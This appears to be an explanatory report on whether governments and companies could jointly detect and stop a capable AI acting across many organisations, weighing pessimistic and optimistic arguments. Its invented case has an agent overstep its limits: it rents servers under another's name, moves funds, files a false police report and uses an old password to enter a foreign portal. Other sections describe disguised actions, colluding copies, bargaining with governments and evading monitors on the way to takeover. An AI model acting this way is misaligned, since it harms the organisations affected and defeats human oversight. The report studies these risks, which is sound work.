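# Could existing institutions coordinate a response to a highly capable AI system acting across them?

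## What a response to an AI acting across institutions would require

AI agents are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser, a code terminal or an email account. Companies let them work for hours with little supervision, and in 2026 some agents entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. Nobody knows how well governments and companies would cope if a far more capable system did this in many organisations and countries at once. They would have to notice it, share what they know, agree on what was happening and stop it lawfully. Researchers disagree on whether today's institutions could do this. Here, cross-institutional AI means an AI system, in one or many copies, whose unauthorised actions affect several organisations, so that no single organisation sees all of them.

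### An invented case

A wholesaler of medical supplies uses an AI agent to collect unpaid invoices. The agent runs on a model from a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models. After following its instructions for a few days, the agent starts taking shortcuts. It opens accounts at two cloud providers, one with the wholesaler's card and one in a contractor's name, and runs extra copies of itself there to get through the backlog. It moves small sums through the wholesaler's bank to pay for the servers. It reports a disputed delivery to the police as a theft because the insurer pays out faster on claims with a crime number. Finally, it uses a password from an old email to enter a foreign health agency's portal and find out why the agency has not paid. Nobody told the agent to take any of these steps, but each one helps it collect the invoices.

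Seven organisations now hold a piece of the story, and each piece has a dull explanation.

| Who | What they can see | The ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| First cloud provider | A new business customer with a valid card, renting servers day and night | A busy firm, or at worst a stolen card |
| Second cloud provider | A contractor's account running similar software | Another small customer |
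| Bank | Dozens of small payments, all with the right credentials | Careless bookkeeping or invoice fraud |
| Police force | One web form about a missing delivery | A petty theft or a hoax |
| Health agency abroad | A login at three in the morning from a rented server | A reused password |
| Wholesaler | Invoices clearing faster than usual | The agent works well |
| Developer | One long session among millions, with each action on record | Heavy but normal use |

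The police report has a real counterpart. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, a model made by Anthropic sent a false murder tip through a Philadelphia police website in July 2026, the tip went to spam, and the police did not know about it until the company told them in October.

Nobody in the invented case is negligent. The bank blocks a card, the health agency resets a password, and both close the file, which is easy to do because the agent mostly works through genuine accounts. In joint guidance on AI agents, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain warn that when an action runs under an agent's trusted identity, the audit logs may look legitimate and detection may come late, TechInformed reported. The agencies were describing a person manipulating a trusted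 agent, but the logs would look just as legitimate if the agent had strayed by itself.

### The response chain

A joint response to the wholesaler's agent would take six steps, called the response chain: notice, share, attribute, decide, act, and keep up as the system adapts. Existing handbooks have fewer steps. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses detection, verification, response and recovery, which is close to the standard sequence for computer incidents from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). That sequence suits an organisation whose own staff hold the logs and can shut the system down. When seven organisations in two countries hold the evidence, sharing the facts, establishing the cause and deciding who gives the order become separate steps, and each can fail on its own.

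To *notice* anything, someone has to read the right records, which are held in two places. When a vendor hosts an agent, the vendor keeps the step-by-step record of its actions, while the companies whose systems it touched keep the logs of those systems, as a security firm's co-founder pointed out in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. The wholesaler's bank can see the payments but not the instructions behind them. The developer has the instructions but may not know that the portal's owner objects. Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 warned that ordinary security tools, which monitor networks, devices and identities, may miss unauthorised actions by agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

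*Sharing* means that the bank, the cloud providers, the health agency and the developer pass their records to someone who compares them. Slides from the same workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish information sharing, a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, from incident reporting, a formal notice to a designated authority. The invented case needs both. However, the bank has no reason to send a fraud file to a foreign health agency until someone suspects a link, and hardly anyone can suspect a link until the files are compared. The developer is the most likely to break this deadlock, because its record covers every action the agent took through its model.

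*Attribution* means establishing who or what caused the events: a state, criminals, a company's test, or an AI acting on its own. The answer determines which rules apply. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for what they call an "SI control incident". According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the term covers significant uninstructed actions by one or more agents that compromise the limits or oversight set by their operator. "SI" stands for super intelligence, which US agencies now use for all AI under an executive order, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, so the label does not indicate how capable the agent is.

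The word "uninstructed" in that definition is hard to apply. If a criminal hides a command in a web page and the agent follows it, the agencies treat the action as instructed and do not count it as a control incident, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The same forty bank transfers could therefore be a control incident or a crime, depending on whether the agent followed a hidden command. Only the developer or the wholesaler is likely to have a record of that command. Intelligence agencies may know whether a foreign state was running an operation at the time. Re-running the agent may not reveal why it made the transfers, because a model can behave differently under similar conditions.

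To *decide* is to choose a measure and accept its consequences. Closing two cloud accounts disrupts almost nothing, and a manager at each provider can do it. Withdrawing a model that hospitals and payroll systems depend on would disrupt far more, and the decision would probably go to the developer's chief executive, ministers and, if somebody objects, the courts. Gruetzemacher's list of measures for a hostile system ranges from closer monitoring and targeted isolation to shutting down power supplies.

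The people who decide on a response are often not the ones who can carry it out. Cloud staff delete servers, the developer cuts off the model, the bank freezes payments, and police may need a warrant before they seize a machine. Acting in one place may achieve little, because an agent that reaches many connected services can carry on after its host machine goes offline. This is why the NIST workshop also discussed withdrawing the agent's credentials.

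The need to *keep up* is less familiar from ordinary fraud work. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental loss of control, which ends once someone breaks the link between the systems, from the adversarial kind, in which the system works against the response. An adversarial system might leave dormant copies on scattered devices and start again when the restrictions ease. The seven organisations would then have to go through the earlier steps repeatedly and quickly. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants at the workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react.

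### Expertise, facts and the right to act

In this dispute, "breadth of intelligence" can mean either the range of expertise that an institution can draw on or the range of facts that it can collect, and an argument about one does not carry over to the other. A large government has wide expertise because it employs or can call in epidemiologists, fraud examiners, cryptographers and lawyers. But it may do badly at collecting facts, since the records of the wholesaler's agent belong mostly to private companies, some of them abroad. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international expert review under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists the largely proprietary nature of developers' information about their products among the main obstacles to managing AI risks. In the invented case, the developer knows one model deeply but cannot see the bank's ledger. Its record lists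 everything that the agent did through the model, but not what those actions caused at the bank, the police force or the health agency. None of these organisations can see both the actions and their effects until they share their information.

The organisation that knows what is happening may also not be the one with the legal authority to stop it. The health agency can lock its own portal but has no power over a server in another country. The police in the wholesaler's country could perhaps get a warrant for that server, but they have only a form about a missing delivery. The October practices ask companies to report control incidents voluntarily to the NSA and to CAISSI, the AI testing and standards centre at NIST. Such a report informs a government office but does not by itself give it the power to order anything stopped.

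Poor information can also lead organisations to overreact. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, assesses AI systems separately for observability and controllability, roughly whether people can see what a system is doing and whether they can contain it. It worries that an organisation that cannot see how far an incident reaches will suspend the whole system.

### Loss of control and its degrees

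Most of this literature is concerned with loss of control, and definitions of it differ in ways that matter for coordination. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), instead referred to "no clear path to regaining control." The newer wording includes cases where people could still regain control at extreme cost, and a joint response could make a difference in those cases. Gruetzemacher bases his scheme on this distinction. Governments need response plans for cases where recovery is extremely costly, but when recovery is impossible, the only useful preparation is the kind that prevents the situation from arising.

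The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control more broadly than the 2025 Report, as risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a ...". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, noted that a coding system which wipes a company's database against orders would meet the European definition but not the 2025 Report's.

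Their answer was to divide loss of control into three degrees. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in them, and judged only 12 concrete enough to estimate their economic cost. They sorted the 12 by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). A *deviation* does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and causes the most severe harm possible, such as human extinction. The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion of economic damage, which is the US government's 2011 threshold for a national-level cyberattack on data, adjusted for inflation.

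The categories are more useful than the number, because Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both axes of their graph. The graph therefore cannot distinguish a large disaster that is easy to stop from a smaller one that is hard to stop, and how hard a disaster is to stop matters most for coordination.

On this scale, the wholesaler's agent is a deviation because its copies all rely on the developer's model, and the developer can cut them off. If the agent has copied the model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model) onto the rented servers, no single company can shut it down, and stopping it means finding every server. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption can cause people to lose control even if no AI takes it. A bank that can no longer trust its own payment records, for example, has lost some control.

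Experts differ widely on how likely severe forms of loss of control are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says loss of control would require a system with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of relevant properties such as deception and self-preservation, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on that evidence. This is a grade for the evidence, not a probability, and the models in those studies date from mid-2025 or earlier.

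### Three levels of capability

The difficulty of carrying out the response chain depends on the AI system's capabilities. This report introduces the three capability levels below, which no laboratory or agency uses.

Level 1 covers the agents of 2026. They can work for hours, find weak passwords and misconfigured systems, and do damage in several places, but they make mistakes and usually leave records that investigators can piece together. The invented case is at level 1. Level 2 is a system that matches expert teams in many fields and runs in many copies. At that level, the wholesaler's agent would know the bank's fraud rules as well as the bank's staff do, and might plant evidence pointing to a criminal gang. Level 3 is a system well beyond the abilities of any human organisation, which might foresee each countermeasure before anyone proposed it. Nobody has observed such a system, so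 claims about level 3 rest on argument alone.

The strongest systems of late 2026 belong at level 1, with some traits of level 2. In February the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described agents that reliably failed on longer tasks, but that description quickly became outdated. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated in May that Claude Mythos Preview could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours or more, which is about as far as its tests can reliably measure. In September OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the "Critical" level for computer attacks in its own safety framework, the first of its models to reach that level. Agents can also act together in large numbers. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July. But these systems still lack independence across many kinds of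 work. Help Net Security reported in September that a person had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed. Experience from 2026 is therefore good evidence about level 1 but unreliable evidence about level 2.

There are three positions on whether existing institutions could coordinate a response. The first is that they could not, because the facts, expertise and legal powers lie with organisations that answer to different laws and work more slowly than software. The second is that they could, because companies and cyber agencies already deal with fast attacks across borders, and an AI system needs accounts, servers and electricity that people can cut off. The third, which Gruetzemacher shares, is that they could only if they planned in advance who tells whom, who decides and what they may shut down.

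## The case that existing institutions could not coordinate

Most people who hold this view came to it by asking whether AI systems could take power away from humanity altogether. They did not write about the response chain specifically. But an AI could take power only if attempts to stop it failed at some step, and their texts contain five arguments for why that would happen.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion | Capability level | Support |
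|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unity | Copies of one system may share a goal. Institutions have separate mandates. | The copies work together better than the institutions do. | 2 | Mostly reasoning, with a little evidence from level 1 |
| Disguise | Each institution sees only a few actions. Each action looks harmless by itself. | No institution has grounds to raise the alarm. | 1 if the disguise is accidental, 2 if it is deliberate | Evidence at level 1, reasoning at level 2 |
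| Dependence | Institutions increasingly see and communicate through AI. That AI may be unreliable in the same way as the system they want to stop. | Institutions cannot trust their own information or count on their orders taking effect. | 2 | Reasoning from a present trend |
| Speed | An AI acts within minutes. Joint decisions take days. | Each measure comes too late. | 1 for fast attacks, 3 for sudden gains in power | Evidence at level 1, reasoning at level 3 |
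| Bargaining | Institutions want different things. An AI can offer or threaten those things. | Some institutions protect the AI from the others. | 2 or 3 | Reasoning only |

### Many copies with one goal

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, quantified the first argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He imagined AI systems that are no cleverer than skilled people and can do any job a person could do remotely from a computer. He assumed that training the first such system takes 10³⁰ computing operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computers used for training could then provide 10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of work, or about 300 million years. The owner could run some 300 million copies for a year, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. The inputs are rough guesses based on a forecasting report by the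 researcher Ajeya Cotra, but the result would still be very large if they were wrong by a factor of ten.

A police force, a bank and a health agency operate under different laws, and each may be right to put its own work first. Millions of copies of an AI system with a common goal would not be divided in this way. Karnofsky argues that spreading AI among many companies and governments would not remove this advantage if the AIs were willing to side with each other against people.

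However, he assumes the common goal and leaves the reasons for it to other essays. Copies of a model have the same weights but usually different users and instructions. A copy collecting the wholesaler's invoices has no obvious reason to help one working for a customer who refuses to pay. The hundreds of agents that joined the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 are evidence that agents can work together at level 1, but one attack is weak evidence of a lasting common goal. Similarity also helps the defenders, because a weakness they find in one copy is probably in all of them.

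Whether different AI systems would cooperate is more disputed. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) describes the view of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AGIs (AI systems with general abilities like a person's) to reach agreements that give each at least as much as it could win by fighting. Ideally, they would read each other's code and adopt a shared goal. The essay argues that this probably won't go so smoothly, because an AI's values may not fit into an explicit formula and one AI may be unsure whether another is lying about the code it runs.

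*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that AIs may not need to discuss anything to coordinate. Two suspects who know each other well and have agreed to say they were in a café can give matching answers about what they ate, even if they never discussed the food. The analogy only works for AIs that can predict each other extremely well.

### Harmless pieces

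The wholesaler's agent shows how disguise can arise by accident. In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) described how it could become deliberate. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and a system that seeks influence would score well because good scores lead people to use it more widely. Early on, such a system would make itself useful while "looking as innocuous as possible", for example by earning money for its owners and giving sensible policy advice. If people then give more responsibility to the systems that seem well behaved, they reward the appearance of good behaviour.

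Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce such systems. He sees a reason for optimism in the fact that training changes a model gradually, so the model might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to gain anything from pretending.

Karnofsky's examples are closer to what a bank or cloud provider would see. A human ally of the AI could rent servers while appearing to run a trading firm. Or the AIs on a company's own servers could produce convincing signs of profitable work while using the machines for something else.

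Some evidence supports the accidental version, including the cyber agencies' warning about logs that look legitimate. The deliberate version, a long campaign of disguise, has only reasoning about level 2 systems to support it.

The best reply is that a long campaign gives people many chances to catch it. Suppose an AI takes 50 disguised actions, each with a 2% chance of making somebody look more closely. If the chances are independent, the probability that nobody looks more closely at any of them is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. But a closer look helps only if the person who takes it has someone to tell, and a capable system might keep repeating a method that has already escaped notice.

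If the AI reasons in words, its developer may also be able to read what it is planning, which would give investigators more evidence. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe a fictional AI called Sable that reasons in raw numbers instead. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the notes to a video version of the story, lists this among the abilities that the most powerful models did not have but could plausibly gain within a few years.

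Karnofsky concedes that if the threat became obvious to everyone, people could attack or shut down the few areas where most of the servers are. The AIs in his scenario therefore have to stay hidden until they control a safe site.

### Watching AI through AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments serve people partly because they need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. AI could replace people in all of these roles. Competition would encourage this, since a company or state that insisted on close human oversight would fall behind its rivals.

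Much of their paper is about who benefits from the economy and the state, but the same process would weaken a joint response. Ministers might rely on AI for advice on existing law and what new laws to pass. An oversight board reviewing an AI's decision might need another AI to understand it. Eventually, orders might stop working. In *What failure looks like*, military leaders give an order, find that nothing happens, and discover that their emergency response depends on the same automated systems.

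Christiano calls attempts to suppress influence-seeking systems "immune systems". They work only while the people or programs running them understand something that the AI does not. If AI becomes more sophisticated than people, the immune system has to be automated as well, and the AI inside it may also come to seek influence.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state, the economy and public opinion can influence each other in harmful ways as well as keep each other in check. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both government policy and public attitudes. Using one institution to correct another can also create a new problem. A state that pays its citizens out of AI profits may prevent poverty, but it also makes them dependent on the state when it no longer depends on their taxes.

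People could gradually lose influence even if every AI system followed its instructions and none plotted against them. In that case, there might never be an incident to trigger an institutional response.

In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea of having several AIs watch each other. They compare it to a few children governing a city of sociopaths by rewarding anyone who informs on a plot, which lasts only until the sociopaths can take the rewards for themselves. They add that separately trained models can already send each other secret messages. This messaging is evidence of an ability at level 1, but the claim that AI monitors would betray people concerns much more capable systems.

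Dependence is the weakest of the five arguments about existing institutions, because officials in 2026 can still telephone a colleague abroad, compare records by hand or send an engineer to a server hall. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kulveit and colleagues and of similar scenarios, points out that these accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress slowed, or if institutions deliberately kept people in key posts, dependence might never grow enough to prevent coordination. A safeguard also does not always have to be as clever as the system it restrains. For example, a bank's spending limit blocks a payment that exceeds it, whatever the agent's reasons for making the payment.

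### Speed

An AI can be too fast for institutions by acting quickly or by becoming powerful quickly. The evidence is about quick action by level 1 agents. Participants in the NIST workshop feared that these agents' failures would outpace human responders.

In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano adds that people may at the same time become slower to understand what is happening, because very numerous and fast AIs with deep expertise could make the world hard to follow. At present, people who deploy an AI system often have to understand the field it works in, but AI may take over that work too. The people who have to attribute an incident would then start with less knowledge.

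Sudden gains in power fall under level 3. *Un-unpluggability* argues that if something becomes powerful fast enough, people cannot react in time even if they have the access needed to turn it off. It also asks who "we" are when someone says we can just unplug an AI, and how we would agree to do it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the extreme case in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his scenario, as a reading group summarised it in *Superintelligence 8*, an AI comes to drive most of its own improvement and becomes substantially more capable than the rest of civilisation combined. It makes a long-term plan and pretends to be friendly until it is ready to act openly. By the time anyone noticed, it would be too late for institutions to make any useful decisions.

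A commenter in the same reading group, in *Superintelligence 6*, thought Bostrom's case for such a jump was insufficient because he did not indicate how large the increase in effort or ability would have to be, and because his argument was too qualitative to distinguish AI from other technologies. The commenter did not claim that a jump was impossible.

A program or the night staff can act quickly, without a committee, where a mistake would do little harm, as with a blocked card or a suspended cloud account. Speed remains a serious problem for the most disruptive measures, because few organisations would delegate those to a program or the night staff.

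### Playing institutions against each other

In Karnofsky's scenario, AIs could avoid fighting everyone at once by recruiting human allies through deception, threats or genuine promises of better treatment later. The AIs could give these allies valuable inventions or ways to make money, and the allies could use the proceeds to buy property and servers that would officially belong to humans. AIs that already operated military equipment might persuade a government to help defend their site. Other countries might then hesitate to attack the site, as they do with many small countries today, especially if the scale of the threat remained unclear.

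If the wholesaler's agent were a level 2 system, it might offer the government of the second cloud provider's country a list of weaknesses in a rival's power grid in exchange for keeping its servers on. The other governments would then face a diplomatic dispute as well as a technical problem.

If there were several powerful AIs, they might bargain with each other and leave people out. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* that the AIs could jointly build a single successor to represent their combined goals.

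The Spectator objected in its review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book that a machine that has to trick, bribe or frighten people is still vulnerable to them, and that they could still switch it off. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that it could copy itself everywhere. That might make it hard to switch off, but it would also make it less dependent on allies, so the bargaining argument applies mainly to the period before it has spread.

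During that period, the AI takes a risk with every offer it makes, because the recipient may report it. Its promises are also unreliable, since a system that is becoming more powerful can break an agreement once it no longer needs its partner. A careful government would see this, but a frightened official or a businessman who thinks he is dealing with an ordinary investor might not.

### What a chain of six steps implies

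Each argument threatens different parts of the response chain. Disguise makes it harder to notice an incident, for example, while bargaining makes it harder to decide and act. A simple calculation illustrates how moderate weaknesses could add up. Suppose that each of the six steps succeeds with probability 0.8 and that the steps are independent. The whole response then succeeds with probability

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26.

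Institutions that succeed at each step 80% of the time would fail at the whole task about 75% of the time. To succeed at the whole task 90% of the time, they would need to succeed at each step about 98% of the time.

The 0.8 is invented, but the model has bigger problems. It treats the six steps as independent, when they are correlated. Agencies with good contacts among developers are likely to be better at noticing, sharing and attributing. If all six steps always succeeded or failed together, the response would succeed with probability 0.8. But an opponent has to break only one step and can choose the weakest, which may lower the probability below 0.26. If we know only that each step works 80% of the time, the probability of overall success could be anything from 0 to 0.8.

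If people can make a second, independent attempt at each step, its chance of success rises to 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, and the whole response succeeds with probability 0.96⁶, or about 0.78. But the second attempt may fail for the same reason as the first. "Defence in depth" uses several protections so that safety does not rely on any one of them, and Dung and Mai similarly argue that its success depends on how correlated the protections' failures are. Correlation therefore helps when every step has to work, but hurts when one successful attempt is enough. A level 2 system that learned from the first attempt would make the second less likely to succeed.

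Finally, one actor can sometimes bypass the chain, as when a developer cuts off its own agent. If this works half the time, independently of everything else, the original probability of 0.26 rises to about 0.63. This is a realistic hope at level 1, unless the AI runs on stolen weights.

### Whether smaller incidents would help

A second attempt is useful only if people survive the first failure and learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that either will happen. In *Will there be warning shots?* (August 2025), they say that AI models have already cheated on coding problems and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and that humanity's response has been "a collective shrug". Since then, however, US agencies have published their voluntary practices for control incidents.

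They are also pessimistic because nobody can yet trace an AI's misbehaviour to its cause and fix it, the way NASA's engineers traced the probable cause of the 1967 Apollo 1 fire to particular wires and fixed the design. They also argue that there would be no warning at level 3, because a superintelligent AI would not make a clumsy attempt that people could survive. A survivable disaster would come from a weaker AI, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, companies might say that they needed to build better AI for defence.

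Christiano also worries that if people become good at correcting small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to take expensive precautions. He expects an unrecoverable failure to happen when institutions are already under strain, such as during a war or a natural disaster. Karnofsky compares the warning signs to those before a civil war, when there are some signs but people can start fighting very suddenly once they see a chance to win.

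The US response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik is better evidence that institutions can prepare after a shock than that they can manage a crisis while it is happening. *Warning shots* describes how the launch led Congress to pass a large education bill in less than a year, and how the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled by 1959. But Congress had months to act, and the satellite was not interfering with its work.

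Critics object that the case for level 3 is too speculative. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* quotes Mechanize, an AI start-up, as complaining that Yudkowsky and Soares support their conclusion with vague theory, parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) also treats important parts of the argument as open. Present systems are far from level 3. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* says that today's AIs can hack into technology companies' secure systems but are not yet "willing or able" to disable the power grid of the whole north-eastern United States.

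Even Yudkowsky and Soares think institutions are capable of coordinating. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, they point out that governments already restrict uranium enrichment and strictly regulate new drugs, and they want a ban on developing more advanced AI. They also support emergency shutdown procedures for data centres and off switches in AI chips, as cheap measures that might help in marginal cases. But they are pessimistic about stopping a superintelligent AI after someone has built it.

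## The case that they could

Optimists about institutions usually begin by questioning the idea of superintelligence. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that intelligence matters less than power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. An AI could likewise be very capable and still have little power if people limit what it can reach. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable, but they expect financial controls, safety regulations and similar checks to stop it from turning that capability into catastrophic power.

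The essay discusses the risks of AI in general and does not examine the response chain, but it and similar works support five arguments that existing institutions could carry out that response. Large institutions already combine more expertise than any person has. People control the buildings, power and hardware that AI needs. A system that acts across many organisations gives people many chances to discover it. A single organisation with the right switch may be able to stop the system. Defenders can also use capable AI.

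### Institutions as collective intelligences

Some optimists say superhuman intelligences already exist, because companies and states can do things no individual could. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* counts an organisation's computers as part of the organisation. On that view, a police force becomes more intelligent when it adopts better AI, so a rogue system would face institutions that improve as AI improves. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* compares future machines to corporations, which already have legal rights, act without caring about people, and have done both great damage and great good.

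People can also restrain an organisation that knows more than they do. A bank supervisor may understand less about trading than the bank's traders, but it can demand records, impose fines and withdraw the bank's licence. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* leaves open whether such methods keep working as a group becomes more intelligent or work only by limiting its intelligence.

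Yudkowsky replies in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* that adding people improves some kinds of thinking much more than others. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because thousands of people can work on the parts at the same time. But if a company the size of Microsoft had played Go in 2010, it would have played little better than its strongest employee. Garry Kasparov won a chess game against "the World", a team of thousands who voted on their moves. A larger group also doesn't think faster, and companies often choose worse strategies than their cleverest employee would. An AI might run much faster than people, improve its own algorithms and add copies of itself that cooperate perfectly.

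AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* uses Bostrom's distinction between speed, collective and quality superintelligence, and places companies closest to the collective kind. They do well when they can divide a task into many pieces small enough for one person. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, says in *Why Not Just Think of AGI Like a Corporation?* that SpaceX is superhuman at designing rockets only in the sense that a calculator is superhuman at arithmetic.

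Much of the response can be divided among many people. Thousands can search logs, freeze accounts and inspect server halls at once. Attribution, like Go, is harder to divide, because someone has to see that a theft report, a late-night login and forty small payments have the same cause. A decision to withdraw a model that hospitals use is also hard to divide. Yudkowsky's reply therefore applies mainly to attributing, deciding and keeping up with the AI. He also assumes that institutions must outplay the AI, when a competent strategy may be enough, as it probably is against the agents of 2026.

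Institutions lose their advantage in expertise against a level 2 system, and its copies can share what they know more easily than seven organisations can. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will become much more capable than that. AI outclasses people at chess, but they say there are few real-world tasks in which it could outclass people who use AI themselves. In many fields, they argue, chance limits how well anyone can do, and skilled people are already close to that limit.

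In April 2025 they also made the testable prediction that AI would not clearly beat trained people, especially teams, at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. In their view, experiments in which an AI persuades people to give money to charity do not settle the matter, because people often give willingly. A good test would be whether an AI can persuade a cloud engineer to risk her job by leaving a suspicious server on. If AI turned out to be much better than people at this kind of persuasion, the case for level 2 would lose one of its main supports.

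### Who controls the hardware

In 2016 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, responded to a scenario in which AI wipes out humanity by asking, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He suggested that people would then turn the computers off. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) treats this as one version of an argument from "checkpoints", the points at which people could still intervene. Blake Richards and colleagues make another version, in which an AI depends on people for energy, chips and data centres, much as people depend on plants for oxygen. They argue that it could do without people only in a fully automated economy, and that society would have many opportunities to reconsider before building one.

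RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the most detailed study of what an AI would have to do in the physical world. Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, examined whether an AI could kill every human with nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or greenhouse gases, but not whether it would want to. Vermeer summarised their findings in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*.

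Nuclear weapons would probably not kill everyone, even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually restore the species. A combination of diseases might come close to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The most potent greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable, but an AI would have to get a few hundred million tonnes of them produced without inspectors finding out.

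Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to get people's help while hiding its purpose, and the ability to keep running without people. It would need the last of these to keep acting against survivors after society had started to collapse. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the RAND report describes AI as currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own. Vermeer calls each scenario immensely challenging, but his team did not rule all of them out.

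These requirements give institutions specific things to protect, such as chemical plants and weapons controls. However, the study is weaker evidence about coordination than it may seem. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an AI process could devastate the world's institutions without killing everyone. In RAND's nuclear scenario, for example, people would survive, but perhaps no working agencies would be left to coordinate a response.

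The Existential Risk Observatory raised a different objection in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It argued that once people had lost control, an AI would have no reason to hurry and could use simple methods, such as ordering one part of the population to kill another. On this view, the loss of control is the decisive event, and RAND studied only what happens after it. Whether institutions could prevent that loss is a separate question, and the one that matters for the response chain.

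Control of the hardware is a strong advantage against the agents of 2026. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown before it could cause humanity to lose control. The advantage shrinks at level 2 because people can own a machine without controlling what it does. RAND warned in a paper on robotics that a software update might be enough to make millions of robots serve hostile AI. A system with many copies could also rent servers from companies that did not know what they were hosting.

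Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints fail at level 3. A superintelligent AI could earn money on financial markets, break into military networks and store backups in many places. It could also become so entangled with power grids and payment systems that turning it off would badly damage society. RAND has studied options for shutting AI down worldwide, but a government would have to accept that damage to use them.

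### Fifty chances of discovery

An AI that works across many organisations has to deal with many people and security systems, and any of them might notice something odd. Suppose that it makes 50 contacts, such as opening an account or logging in to a portal, and that each has an independent 5% chance of attracting attention. The probability that nobody notices any of them is

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08.

The AI would have a 92% chance of being noticed at least once, compared with 64% in the earlier example. The whole difference comes from assuming a 5% chance of being noticed per contact instead of 2%. Nobody has measured the true figure, and other assumptions matter just as much.

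| Assumption | Calculation | Chance that the AI escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Each contact has a 5% chance of attracting attention, and one is enough | 0.95⁵⁰ | 8% |
| People must notice at least two contacts before they can see a link | 0.95⁵⁰ + 50 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴⁹ | 28% |
| Only one in ten people who notice a contact understand what it means | 0.995⁵⁰ | 78% |
| The AI chooses contacts with only a 1% chance of attracting attention | 0.99⁵⁰ | 61% |
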